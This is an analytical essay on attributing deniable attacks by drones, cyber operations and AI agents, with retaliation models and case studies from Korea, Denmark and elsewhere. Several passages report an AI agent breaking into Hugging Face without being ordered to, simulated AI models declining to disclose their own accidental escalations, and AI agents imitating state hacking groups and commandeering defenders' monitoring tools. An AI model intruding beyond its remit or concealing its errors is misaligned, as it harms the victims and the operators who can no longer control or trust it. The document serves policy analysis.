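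Pischedda and Cheon, by contrast, found that whether respondents read that Russia had claimed or denied responsibility for the explosion made no significant difference to their support for an airstrike or war against Russia. Sukin and Hedgecock surveyed cadets at the US Military Academy and found that deniable attacks made them more likely to favour escalation, but with milder measures. The researchers think people want to hit back so that the sponsor doesn't conclude that hiding its role works.

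These results conflict less than they seem to. Sukin and Hedgecock varied how the attack was carried out, using cyber operations and proxies, whereas the other two studies varied what the accused government said afterwards. Pischedda and Cheon also asked about very severe responses, and a denial may have more effect on support for milder ones. The experiments suggest that a denial may soften retaliation but is unlikely to prevent it. Even this conclusion is tentative, because none of the participants was a head of government with access to secret intelligence.

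### Soviet pilots over Korea

The best-documented case of a victim keeping its attacker's secret comes from the Korean War, when the two sides were already fighting each other. Between late 1950 and spring 1953, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel to fly fighters and operate anti-aircraft weapons. They shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft, according to Soviet records. American intelligence soon detected them, but the US government said nothing publicly. According to a review in Lawfare, the secret lasted until the United States declassified intelligence documents about half a century later.

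The political scientist Austin Carson calls this "tacit collusion" in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015). If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots were shooting down their airmen, they might have demanded a wider war. By hiding the pilots, Moscow made it easier for Washington to resist such demands. The secrecy also showed each government that the other was trying to keep the war limited.

Carson developed the theory in a 2018 book, *Secret Wars*. Three scholars review the book and Carson replies in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), which reports that the theory correctly explains 12 of the 16 interventions the book examines in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. But none of these wars turned into a general war between the intervening powers while it lasted, so they can't show how often such secrecy fails.

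The reviewers also doubt how far the theory applies elsewhere. John Schuessler argues that the great powers could accept losing these wars, and that they would not behave this way in a war over Taiwan. Dan Reiter points out that a state can hide an intervention only if a fairly small force is enough. China could not have driven UN forces out of North Korea with a small one. Jessica Weeks objects that a democratic leader who responds in secret may look weak to voters. Carson accepts this, but replies that a leader can combine a modest public response with a riskier secret one, as President Johnson did in Vietnam and Laos.

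Cormac and Aldrich accept Carson's argument that secrecy can prevent escalation, but also describe a more aggressive use of it. A state can take a series of small steps, each too minor to justify a strong response, and learn what it can get away with. The victim's silence helps both sides if the sponsor is hiding its role to keep a conflict small, but encourages further steps if the sponsor is testing the victim's resolve. The victim can't tell these motives apart from a single denial, so it has to watch whether the sponsor's later acts stay within a limit. Soviet acts in Korea largely did, since Moscow kept its pilots away from territory where the enemy might capture them.

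Such a secret would also be harder to keep now. In Korea, two governments controlled most of the evidence, whereas today journalists use satellite images and private security firms publish reports on hackers. Cormac and Aldrich argue that governments can still decline to acknowledge what everyone can see. In February 2018, dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria, and the lack of official acknowledgement helped defuse a potential crisis.

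### Why a victim that knows may say nothing

Britain faced this choice in September 2022, when a Russian fighter fired two missiles at an unarmed British surveillance plane. The defence secretary, Ben Wallace, told Parliament the next month that a Russian jet had "released a missile in the vicinity of" the plane, and that Moscow blamed a technical malfunction. The Ministry of Defence publicly accepted this explanation. A year later, three senior Western defence sources gave the BBC a different account, in an article republished by RNZ (2023). They said that the first missile had simply missed, and that Russian communications intercepted by the British plane showed the pilot believed he had permission to fire.

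The British government may have wanted to hide exactly what its plane could hear, or to avoid public demands for retaliation. It also seems to have had evidence that Moscow had not ordered the attack. Newsday's *The BBC says a Russian pilot tried to shoot down a British* reports that the pilot had received an ambiguous command from a ground station, and that a fellow pilot tried to stop him. The official excuse was false, but it was much safer to accept than it would have been if the intercepts had contained an order from the Kremlin.

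Victims of cyber operations also have sources to protect. Sukin and Hedgecock add that publishing the evidence may draw attention to flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

A government may also keep quiet because it has no good response. If it accuses a foreign power and then does nothing, it shows its weakness. Edwards and colleagues describe a gap in Europe between what armed forces could do about drones and what governments would authorise. European officials gave the researchers another explanation for their silence, saying that each government had concentrated on its own response instead of connecting incidents across Europe. This could explain why there was no joint accusation, but it does little to explain why no government accused Russia over a drone above its own airport.

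Those governments may have lacked evidence. A government may stay silent because it knows who did it and wants to avoid a crisis, or because it has no idea who did it. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from silence and have little reason to treat it as tacit confirmation.

Silence may also mislead the sponsor. Troitskiy describes a dilemma for Western governments that publicly play down such incidents. Presumably part of the dilemma is that playing them down calms the public but may make Moscow think its warning has worked.

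### What autonomy adds

Most research on deniability is about soldiers, spies and proxies, so applying it to autonomous systems involves some inference. A drone has no crew aboard, so a sponsor that loses one has no prisoner to disown and, unlike Russia after the deaths in Syria, no families to keep quiet. The victim can also shoot the drone down without killing anyone, which makes it easier for both governments to say nothing. But a sponsor that loses little when an operation fails can easily repeat it, so there may be more incidents even if each is less dangerous.

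Autonomy also lets sponsors claim that the system malfunctioned or acted on its own. States that use human proxies have a similar excuse, since, as Sukin and Hedgecock point out, a sponsor can say its proxy defied its wishes. They also note that scholars worry about states using military AI to shift the blame for aggression. An AI agent would in some ways be an ideal proxy because it can't defect or talk to the press. Its logs may be as damaging as a defector's testimony, but the operator can delete them.

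A militia has its own aims, so a state can plausibly claim that it disobeyed. An operator that says its software disobeyed, however, is admitting that the system was faulty or badly supervised. Even if the victim believes the operator, it may reasonably want compensation or want the system shut down.

An intrusion can also fall somewhere between an order and an accident. An official might tell an AI agent to find out what a foreign ministry is planning and leave the method to the agent. If the agent breaks into the ministry, nobody ordered the intrusion, but everyone involved could have expected it. The lack of an order would protect a leader much as Poindexter's silence protected Reagan.

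### When a malfunction is believable

In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2026) study how a government can make the outcome of a secret action look like the outcome of an acceptable public one. A government that blames a malfunction likewise has to point to a failure that could have produced the result. A drone with a damaged navigation system may drift across a border, but it is unlikely to circle a submarine base for an hour and then fly home.

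The number of drones that cross a border can also help show whether they were sent there deliberately. If Russia launched 400 drones at Ukraine in one night, and each had an independent 1% chance of straying into Poland, an average of four would stray, and 20 almost never would. However, electronic jamming could send many off course together, so investigators would need to know whether there was jamming along the route. Edwards and colleagues say that some of the drones from Russia's air campaign against Ukraine either drifted into NATO airspace or were sent there.

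A claim that the damage was an accident is harder to judge when an AI agent caused it. In ordinary hacking, a long and skilful intrusion suggests that someone planned it. But the agent that broke into Hugging Face took thousands of purposeful steps, and OpenAI said it had not intended any of this. An agent's skill is therefore weak evidence against an accident, and investigators should pay more attention to what the agent took and whether anyone used it. Answers to a hacking test would be of little use to a spy agency. But if an agent stole a government's negotiating position and the suspected sponsor then seemed to know it at the talks, the excuse would be much less convincing.

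The operator's behaviour afterwards is also informative. A guilty operator usually would not come forward before anyone accuses it and hand over its records. But a state could prepare false records in advance, and it might come forward early to appear honest.

A state that too often blames malfunctions for its attacks will damage its credibility. Suppose it has two real accidents a year and calls both malfunctions. If it also calls one deliberate attack a malfunction, two of its three claims are true, so a victim that cannot tell them apart should give each claim about a 67% probability of being true. If it does this for eight attacks, only two of its ten claims are true, and the probability falls to 20%.

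False claims of an accident could also hurt other states. Because AI agents are new, a victim may have no record of accidents for the state it suspects, so it may judge the claim by how often such claims have proved true in general. Each false claim would then make later honest ones harder to believe. A state that had a real accident could still offer its logs or let foreign experts examine the system, but if the system was a secret military one, the state would have to choose between revealing how it works and looking guilty.

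## How sure a state must be before it retaliates

Retaliation is a gamble on the accused state's guilt. Suppose that punishing the guilty party is worth B to the victim, perhaps because it discourages further attacks. Punishing an innocent party costs C, because it makes a new enemy and leaves the real attacker unpunished. If the probability of guilt is *p*, retaliation is worth *p*B − (1 − *p*)C on average. That beats doing nothing, which counts as zero here, only if

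*p* > C/(B + C)

If striking the wrong state would do four times as much harm as striking the right one would do good, the victim must be more than 80% sure before it retaliates. A minister who would strike at 60% is assuming that the harm is at most 1.5 times the benefit.

How sure a state must be also depends on the response. A government can reverse a mistaken expulsion of diplomats fairly easily. If B and C are both 0.5 for an expulsion, the threshold is 50%, so the same evidence can justify an expulsion but not an air strike.

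### When nobody may have ordered the act

Suppose an AI agent has wrecked a port's cargo systems, and only two states, Red and Green, could have ordered the attack. Investigators put the probability at 86% for Red and 14% for Green. Red's probability is above the 80% threshold, and punishing Red is worth 0.86 × 1 − 0.14 × 4 = 0.30 on average.

But the investigators have assumed that somebody ordered the attack. Suppose they now allow a 30% chance that nobody did, and the evidence separating Red from Green stays the same. The two states then share the remaining 70% in the old proportions:

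| | Somebody certainly ordered it | 30% chance that nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Red ordered it | 86% | 60.2% |
| Green ordered it | 14% | 9.8% |
| Nobody ordered it | 0% | 30% |
| Average value of punishing Red | +0.30 | −0.99 |

The probability that Red ordered the attack is now far below the threshold for retaliation, and better evidence about which state was responsible can't raise it enough. Even if the investigators ruled out Green, it would reach only 70%. They need evidence that somebody gave an order. To bring the probability back to 80%, they must cut the chance of an unordered act from 30% to about 7%, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 6. An intercepted command might be enough, but a long and skilful intrusion would not be, because OpenAI's agents carried one out at Hugging Face without being told to.

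A state can easily overlook the possibility that an escalation was accidental. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises played by AI models, 18 of which included at least one accidental escalation. The simulation privately informed each model of its own accidents and prompted it to consider telling its opponent, but none explicitly did. In one game, the model facing an accidental escalation identified its opponent's signals as unreliable, but attributed this to the opponent's character and did not consider a mechanical failure. Language models may not behave as governments do, but psychologists have long observed people making the same mistake.

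The example also assumes that punishing Red for an act it did not order is as bad as punishing a state that had nothing to do with it. One reason to think so is that a threat can deter only someone who is deciding whether to attack, and here nobody made that decision. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) adds that a powerful AI outside human control may not respond to threats at all. Red's leaders would probably also see the retaliation as unprovoked, because they would know that they had ordered nothing.

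### Would punishing carelessness deter?

Leaders decide how closely to supervise their agents, and the fear of punishment could make them more careful. Writers on nuclear terrorism have made a similar argument. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) proposes a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would consider retaliating against the state whose nuclear material terrorists had used, because the terrorists may be out of reach. Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* also considers how to deter states from letting terrorists obtain a bomb through poor security. A Hoover Institution essay proposes extending punishment to "willful inaction" in the face of catastrophic threats.

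There is some evidence that such threats can work. In 2008, after Islamic Jihad fired rockets at Israel from Gaza, Israel warned Hamas, which governed Gaza, that it would hold Hamas accountable for every attack from the territory. Hamas usually restrained Islamic Jihad afterwards, according to the 2017 paper *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*. But Hamas could watch and police Islamic Jihad, and a government may have much less control over an AI agent run by a company on its territory.

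The effect on the port example can be large. Suppose that, if nobody ordered the attack, there is an 86% chance the agent was Red's. If punishing Red for carelessness does neither good nor harm, the average value of punishing Red rises from −0.99 to +0.04. If it does harm worth 1, the average rises only to −0.22. The decision then depends on how Red would react to being punished for an accident, which forensic evidence cannot establish.

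The nuclear comparison is weakest for open-weight models. Few states have weapons-grade material, and each can guard its own, but anyone can download an open-weight model. Punishing the country that developed the model would not make whoever operates it more careful.

Punishment may also discourage operators from coming forward. OpenAI publicly admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, but a government laboratory that expected an air strike in return would have good reason to keep quiet. A demand for compensation would still give operators a reason to be careful and would be less likely to lead them to conceal their role. Carelessness therefore seems to justify a milder response than an ordered attack does.

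### How attackers hide behind one another

So far the probability of guilt has been a given. In a model by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, it depends partly on how often each suspect attacks, which in turn depends on whom the victim is likely to punish. The model has one defender and *n* possible attackers, and it works in two stages:

1. With probability γ, one attacker, picked at random, gets an opportunity and decides whether to attack. Otherwise nobody has an opportunity.
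2. The defender sees a signal, *s*, and decides whom to punish, if anyone.

The signal stands for everything the defender knows about the incident, such as the target, the servers and the language in the code. It can be wrong in three ways, and each has happened:

- **False alarm:** the defender perceives an attack that nobody made. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database to the FBI. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate one.
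- **Detection failure:** the defender misses a real attack. Iran at first put the damage from Stuxnet down to faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.
- **Misidentification:** the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 the United States initially blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks that came through Abu Dhabi, and sent a strike team there. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

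An attacker gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender punishes it. The defender gains *y* from punishing the attacker and loses 1 − *y* from punishing an innocent party. In the terms used earlier, B is *y* and C is 1 − *y*, so the bar C/(B + C) is 1 − *y*. An 80% bar means *y* is 0.2.

After seeing the signal, the defender works out the probability βᵢ(s) that attacker *i* is guilty:

βᵢ(s) = aᵢπᵢ(s) / [a₀π₀(s) + a₁π₁(s) + … + aₙπₙ(s)]

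Here aᵢ is the probability that attacker *i* attacks, and πᵢ(s) is the probability that its attack would produce the signal s. The terms with a zero subscript cover the case where nobody attacked. The formula is Bayes' rule applied to several suspects. The numerator is the probability that *i* attacks and produces the signal, and the denominator is the total probability of the signal, whether it comes from any attacker or a false alarm. The defender punishes *i* if βᵢ(s) is above 1 − yᵢ.

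Attacker *i*, for its part, attacks if

xᵢ > Σₛ [πᵢ(s) − π₀(s)] rᵢ(s)

where rᵢ(s) is the probability that the defender punishes *i* after signal *s*. The right-hand side adds up, over all signals, how much more likely *i* is to be punished if it attacks than if nobody does. A defender that blames one country for every attack therefore gives the others no reason to hold back.

In equilibrium, no attacker can do better by changing its behaviour, the defender punishes any attacker whose probability of guilt is above the threshold for retaliation, and the defender's beliefs match how often each attacker attacks.

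These equations explain why one attacker's aggression emboldens the others. Suppose that Red and Green attack equally often, and that a piece of malware appears in 90% of Green's attacks and 10% of Red's. Ignoring false alarms, a defender that finds the malware can be 90% sure that Green attacked, which is enough to retaliate if the bar is 80%. If Red starts attacking three times as often, the probability that Green attacked falls to 75%, even though Green has changed nothing. Green can now use the malware without being punished, so it attacks more.

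The process eventually stops because suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes relative to the others. If Red and Green both double their attacks, neither becomes less suspect. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium.

They cite Russia's imitation of North Korea in the Winter Olympics hack and Turla's use of Iranian tools as real examples. Both fit the model only loosely. In each, a state made its attack look like a rival's, but neither shows the model's further prediction that a state would attack more because the rival had become more active.

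The model still gives a good reason to plan for several enemies at once. In an article for The National Interest, Baliga and colleagues warn that concentrating on China and Russia tempts other adversaries to be more aggressive. Extended to false flags, the model predicts that an imitator will tend to choose a state that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. Investigators should therefore be a little wary of unusually clear evidence against a state known for frequent attacks.

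### When better detection weakens deterrence

If a defender detects more attacks and identifies the attackers as well as before, deterrence always improves in this model. It can get worse if the newly detected attacks are especially hard to tell apart. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which Iran faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and punishes a suspect only when it is more than 75% sure:

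| What Iran sees | After a Saudi attack | After an Israeli attack, originally | After an Israeli attack, with better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| An attack that looks Israeli | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| An attack that looks Saudi | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Originally, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. Iran now detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. The effects build up:

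1. An attack that looks Saudi was once certain to be Saudi. At the old rates of attack, the probability is now only 38%, so Iran stops punishing Saudi Arabia.
2. Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity.
3. An attack that looks Israeli is now 62% likely to be Israeli, down from 76%, so Iran stops punishing Israel too.
4. Israel also starts attacking at every opportunity.

The chance of an attack in a given round rises from 43% to 67%. New drone sensors could have the same effect if they mainly detected drones whose operators are hard to tell apart, but not if they detected more drones of every kind.

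Looking for conclusive proof can also make attacks more likely. In another example, the United States suspects North Korea whenever an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, though this could be a false alarm. It then learns that a quarter of North Korea's attacks contain a piece of code that only North Korea uses. Finding the code proves guilt, but not finding it makes a false alarm seem more likely. The United States therefore retaliates less often when the code is missing, and North Korea's probability of attacking rises from 25% to 33%.

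In the model, better information can hurt the defender only if the attacker knows what the defender can detect. This gives a government a reason, besides protecting its sources, to hide what its investigators can do.

Reducing false alarms always helps deter attacks. An AI agent's act that nobody ordered resembles a false alarm because it looks like an attack even though no attacker chose to make one. In the original North Korean example, raising the false-alarm rate from 25% to 40% raises the probability of an attack from 25% to about 35%. If AI agents cause more accidents, states may therefore become more willing to attack on purpose, because victims will be less sure that an attack was deliberate. The analogy isn't exact, since a false alarm does no damage and an unordered act may do a lot.

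### Deciding in advance

The Stimson Center (2025) argues that cyber deterrence is "primarily a question of political resolve" rather than technology. The model partly supports this. A defender that is more willing to retaliate suffers fewer attacks, and one that can commit in advance does better than one that decides after each attack. A defender that decides afterward retaliates less than it would have liked to threaten, because retaliation can't prevent an attack that has already happened.

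A defender should not promise to retaliate more often after every signal of an attack. In one example from Baliga and colleagues, the defender commits to raising its rate of retaliation from 50% to 75% after strong signals and cutting it from 50% to zero after weaker ones. The stronger threat deters so many attacks that most of the weaker signals are then false alarms.

Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed holding governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory. Critics object that a server's location is weak evidence of a government's responsibility. The objection is weaker if investigators have shown that the AI agent behind an attack was operated in the country and that the government ignored warnings.

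A defender may benefit from having fewer options. If it can choose between severe and mild retaliation, it may choose mild retaliation whenever it doubts who attacked, and an attacker that expects this has less to fear. In the model, adding a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, but the model leaves out important dangers, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal, and assumes that the target of retaliation cannot strike back. I would not rely on this result when choosing a response to an attack whose source is in doubt.

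A defender that attributes attacks imperfectly can also try to influence attackers by signalling how well it could retaliate. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) model this in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* and find that signalling sometimes deters an attacker even when the signals are noisy.

### When tolerating an attack is rational

The victim may know who attacked it and still have no useful response. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues study this problem with a model in which one state decides whether to attack and the other decides whether to blame it. Blame can include a counterattack. The attacker may be vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it, and the victim may not know whether it is.

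A victim that knows the attacker is vulnerable always does better by blaming it. If it knows that the attacker is not vulnerable, it should keep quiet unless silence would cost more than a useless accusation. If it doesn't know, it should blame the attacker only when the probability *v* that the attacker is vulnerable satisfies

*v* > (C − *n*)/(*g* + C)

*g* is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is the loss from blaming one that is not vulnerable, and *n* is the loss from doing nothing, such as public anger. (The article's conclusion prints a different formula, which looks like a misprint.) If *n* is zero, the formula has the same form as the retaliation rule, with *g* in place of B.

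Public anger can greatly reduce how sure a government must be before it retaliates. With *g* at 1 and C at 4, the government must be 80% sure if there is no penalty for inaction, 60% sure if the penalty is 1 and 40% sure if it is 2. The same adjustment applies when the doubt is about guilt. In the port example, a penalty of 1 would let the government punish Red when it is 60.2% sure of Red's guilt, even with no new evidence about who ordered the attack.

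Edwards, Furnas and colleagues use the model to explain why Syria did not immediately acknowledge Israel's attack on a nuclear facility it was building. Syria probably knew who was responsible but had no good way to respond, and accusing Israel without acting would have made it look weak. In 2016, by contrast, public pressure led the United States to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work. These explanations are plausible, but nobody can directly measure how much inaction hurts a state, so researchers could use the model to explain almost any decision afterwards.

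The model also implies that neither better attribution nor stronger defences will deter an attacker that blame can't hurt. The victim can only limit its own losses, for example by calming public anger at its silence. But Edwards, Furnas and colleagues find that peace between two states may be more stable if both get better at attribution. Otherwise, an accident or a third party's attack can lead one state to blame the other, which may then attack in return.

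### Should allies vote on it?

An alliance can reduce the risk of mistaken retaliation by requiring several members to agree. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models an imaginary coalition that owns its weapons jointly and votes on whether to use them. For a coalition of four, a majority rule usually gives the best balance between answering real attacks and avoiding mistaken retaliation, and letting one country decide gives the worst.

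To see why, suppose that each ally votes to retaliate 80% of the time after a real attack and 20% of the time when the accused did nothing:

| Voting rule | Retaliates after a real attack | Retaliates by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One country decides | 80% | 20% |
| At least three of four agree | 82% | 2.7% |
| All four agree | 41% | 0.2% |

Unanimity, which resembles NATO's consensus rule, nearly eliminates mistakes but leaves most attacks unanswered. These figures depend on the allies judging independently. As Aambø acknowledges, real allies share intelligence and influence one another. If all four relied on the same report, the risk of a mistake would be 20% under every rule. An act that nobody ordered but that looked like a deliberate attack would probably mislead all of them at once.

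### When almost anyone could be the operator

Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender knows who the possible attackers are, how often each attacks and what traces each would leave. This is reasonable for a few states with long records of hacking, but much less so for AI agents that anyone can download and run.

A large number of unlikely suspects can together be more likely than one obvious suspect. Suppose that Red makes ten attacks a year, half of which leave a particular set of traces. Every other operator attacks once in ten years on average, and very few of those attacks leave the same traces:

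| Number of other operators | Probability that Red did it, if 1% of their attacks leave the traces | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 9% |

If the defender had to be 80% sure before retaliating, it could punish Red if there were 1,000 other operators who rarely left such traces, but not if there were 10,000 or if imitation became slightly easier.

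AI agents may well make imitation easier. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave agents the published profiles of five state hacking groups and set them against AI defenders in simulated networks. The agents broke into a company network in all ten attempts, and 55–80% of the techniques they used matched the profile of the group they were imitating. None of the ten attempts on a military network achieved a clear win. Hacking groups share many techniques, so a match doesn't show that experienced analysts would have blamed the wrong group. In eight of the successful attacks, the agents also used the defenders' own monitoring software to send commands, which was not in any of the profiles. Habits like this might reveal that an attacker used AI, but not who the attacker was.

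Newer models have only partly dealt with unknown operators. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) includes a scenario in which an attacker considers how well its target can detect and attribute a cyberattack, but there are only two states and each knows the other. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, does allow for agents that nobody has observed. Dam's question is whether to strike first against an agent one has located, rather than whether to retaliate. The best choice when no unseen agent acts is certain to remain best on average only if the probability *w* that one does act satisfies

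*w* ≤ *m*/(*m* + *a*(*n* − 1))

Here *m* is how much longer the agent expects to survive by making that choice if no unseen party interferes, *a* is its chance of surviving a step without an attack, and *n* is how many steps ahead it looks. In one example, striking a known aggressor adds 0.722 steps to the agent's expected survival. With *a* at 0.9, the limit is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or about 45%, if the agent looks two steps ahead, and it falls to about 4% if the agent looks 200 steps ahead.

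The limit is always below one half, but it is a worst-case result. It allows for unseen agents that would help an agent that holds back and attack one that strikes. A government with good reason to think unseen agents would not behave this way could act at a higher probability. Dam's result is still a useful warning against treating a list of known enemies as complete.

An attack that needs as much preparation as Stuxnet may have far fewer possible operators than there are people with access to an AI agent. A large number of possible operators matters most where an agent can do great damage with little preparation. In those cases, more traces resembling Red's earlier attacks would help little if thousands of operators could imitate them. A model provider's account records could help far more, because they might rule out nearly everyone else at once.

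## How governments responded to drones of unknown origin

A government can act against a drone itself, by jamming it or shooting it down, or against whoever sent it. Only the second requires it to know much about the operator. In the eleven cases compared here, from 2019 to 2026, governments often tried to stop the drones but only once openly attacked the people they blamed, in February 2024, after a drone had killed three American soldiers in Jordan.

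### Langley and New Jersey

For 17 days in December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, which houses F-22 fighters. A senior general estimated that one drone was about six metres long, according to the Wall Street Journal, which revealed the flights ten months later. The Air Force cancelled night training and moved some of its fighters to another base. Federal law allowed it to shoot down a drone only if it posed an imminent threat, and flying overhead did not count as one. Officials considered jamming, which could have disrupted emergency calls, and directed-energy weapons, which could have endangered airliners.

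The US government never publicly named an operator for the drone flights over Langley Air Force Base. In January 2024, a Chinese student photographed naval vessels with a drone near the shipyard in nearby Newport News, then lost the drone in a tree. He went to prison for six months, but prosecutors did not connect him with the flights over Langley.

The US government eventually concluded that no attacker was behind the drone sightings in New Jersey. Residents reported drones nightly from mid-November 2024, and the FBI received more than 5,000 tips but considered fewer than 100 worth pursuing. Congressman Jeff Van Drew said the drones came from an Iranian "mothership" off the coast, but the Pentagon said there was no such ship. On 16 December, four federal agencies said people had seen a mixture of lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars.

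Two days later the Federal Aviation Administration began a month-long ban on drones over 22 places in the state. A government may reasonably impose a short ban to calm the public even if it doubts that there is a threat, because such a ban disrupts little.

### What Danish ministers said and did

Danish officials hinted to the public much more strongly at who was responsible. After air traffic controllers reported drones over Copenhagen Airport on 22 September 2025, the airport closed for about four hours, disrupting 190 flights. The police attributed the drone flights to a skilled pilot. AP's *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025) reports that officials decided not to shoot the drones down because the airport was full of passengers.

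Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the drone flights the most serious attack so far on Denmark's critical infrastructure, and left open whether Russia was involved. The defence minister, Troels Lund Poulsen, said everything pointed to "a professional actor". On 25 September the head of military intelligence, Thomas Ahrenkiel, said his service lacked the information to name anyone. At the same press conference the head of domestic intelligence, Finn Borch, said, "The risk of Russian sabotage in Denmark is high," according to AFP's *Denmark military intel fails to identify source of drone flights* (2025).

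Both statements could be true, but Borch's was about how likely Russian sabotage was in general. He did not say how much the drone sightings changed that likelihood. A listener could easily have taken his statement for evidence about the drones.

According to Tarociński's *Drones over Denmark*, the Danish government considered requesting NATO consultations under Article 4 but decided against it. It could have requested them without identifying who was responsible. Denmark instead asked its allies directly for help, and ten countries, including the United States and Ukraine, contributed to a force of several hundred soldiers and advisers. Denmark also called up reservists and banned civilian drones nationwide from 29 September to 3 October, while European leaders met in Copenhagen.

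The Danish armed forces sent frigates, infantry fighting vehicles and fighter jets to look for drones around military sites. Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), the Defence Command's own account, says that the number of reports rose as the extra observers arrived. Until 29 September, the military titled every such report "drone incident", even if nobody had confirmed a drone. Ministers therefore received official reports of drone incidents that might have been sightings of gliders.

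Soldiers sometimes used force. Those at one air base tried jamming on 26 September and in one case fired a shotgun, but found no crashed drone afterwards. Two days later, soldiers at the Borris firing range fired 43 rifle shots at an object that had just passed over their camp. About fifteen minutes earlier, someone had checked a similar sighting on a flight-tracking app, which showed an airliner at 2,800 metres.

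Not knowing the operator also made it harder to decide who was in charge. Denmark's Defence Command (Forsvarskommandoen) explains that, under international law, only a state can violate another state's sovereignty. The armed forces therefore have to know whom a drone belongs to before they can call its flight a violation. Until then, an unauthorised flight is normally a matter for the police. The defence minister must approve any use of force by soldiers on behalf of the police. The legal status of the foreign personnel helping Denmark was also unclear. Denmark's letters to their governments said that NATO's agreement on visiting troops applied, although it does not normally cover a national operation.

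The police closed the Copenhagen Airport case in June 2026 without identifying a suspect or establishing that there had been any drones. *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026) quotes the justice minister, Nicolai Wammen, as saying that "the adversary does not reveal itself" in hybrid warfare. This is often true, but the police would also have found no culprit if there had been no adversary. A government that treats the lack of a culprit as typical of hybrid warfare will find it hard to discover that no adversary was involved.

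Denmark's preparations for the next such incident depend less on knowing who flew the drones. The military had been planning a counter-drone force, available from 2027, for use in a crisis or war. It has since redirected the money to equipment that it can also use in peacetime, and has written criteria for using force against unlawful drones. Danish military spending had already risen from about $5.5 billion in 2022 to more than $14 billion in 2025, according to Tarociński. The sightings are very unlikely to have caused that increase, but they may make it easier to sustain.

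### The boarding of the Boracay

France took the most forceful step connected with the Danish sightings when its commandos boarded the Boracay, a tanker in Russia's shadow fleet, off Saint-Nazaire on 27 or 28 September (accounts differ). The ship had been about 90 km south of Copenhagen when the airport closed, and off Denmark's west coast during further sightings two days later, according to Parodi and Adomaitis (2025), in *Sanctioned Tanker's Captain Arrested in France as Danish Drone Mystery Deepens*. The Maritime Executive's *France Boards Shadow Fleet Tanker and Detains Captain and First Officer* reports that President Emmanuel Macron stopped short of linking the ship to the drones.

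The search reportedly found no drones, but it did find two Russian employees of Moran Security Group, a private company founded by former FSB officers. A source quoted in *French probe reveals Russian security agents on seized shadow tanker* (Fouda, 2026) said the employees' job was to watch the crew, make sure the captain followed orders and gather intelligence. The captain's lawyer said they "represented the cargo".

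Edwards and colleagues regard the two men as proof that Russia has militarised its shadow fleet. They also think most of the suspected drones would need a crew of two. But no public evidence suggests either man had flown a drone, and a company with a valuable cargo and a foreign captain might have put guards aboard anyway. The men's presence makes it more plausible that Russian intelligence used the ship, but is little help in judging whether it used the ship for drone flights.

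France could board the ship without settling the question, because the ship appeared to be stateless, which allowed the navy to check its flag. In March 2026 a French court sentenced the captain in his absence to a year in prison and fined him $170,000 for refusing to stop. The Maritime Executive's *French Court Sentences Shadow Fleet Tanker's Captain to One Year in Prison* (2026) reports that any other evidence of a role in the drone flights remained secret. By the time of the sentencing, the tanker was carrying Russian oil again under a new name, Phoenix.

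The French research institute Ifri (2026) describes the boarding as part of a strategy of legal action against selected ships. France wants to reduce Russia's oil income, keep unsafe tankers away from its coast and prevent ships from being used for hybrid attacks. Boarding a tanker can serve the first two aims even if the tanker never launched a drone. Boarding is therefore a useful response when the evidence is poor, but outsiders can infer little from it about how good France's evidence was.

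German special forces had boarded a cargo ship, the Scanlark, at Kiel earlier that September. They suspected its mostly Russian crew of using a drone to photograph a German naval vessel.

### Belgium, Germany and the right to shoot

Belgian and German ministers came closer to accusing Russia. The Belgian government called a meeting of its National Security Council after drones were reported around military bases and Brussels Airport in November 2025. Britain, France and Germany sent specialists to help. Theo Francken, the Belgian defence minister, compared the flights over the Kleine-Brogel air base to a spy operation. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, linked the sightings to the debate over Russian state assets frozen in Belgium. Neither government presented evidence of who had launched the drones.

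In Germany, drone sightings closed Munich Airport twice in early October. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said his government suspected Russia was behind many of the drone flights over the country. Voicing a suspicion puts less pressure on the government to prove its claim or act on it than a formal accusation would, but it still warns Moscow and shows voters that the government is paying attention.

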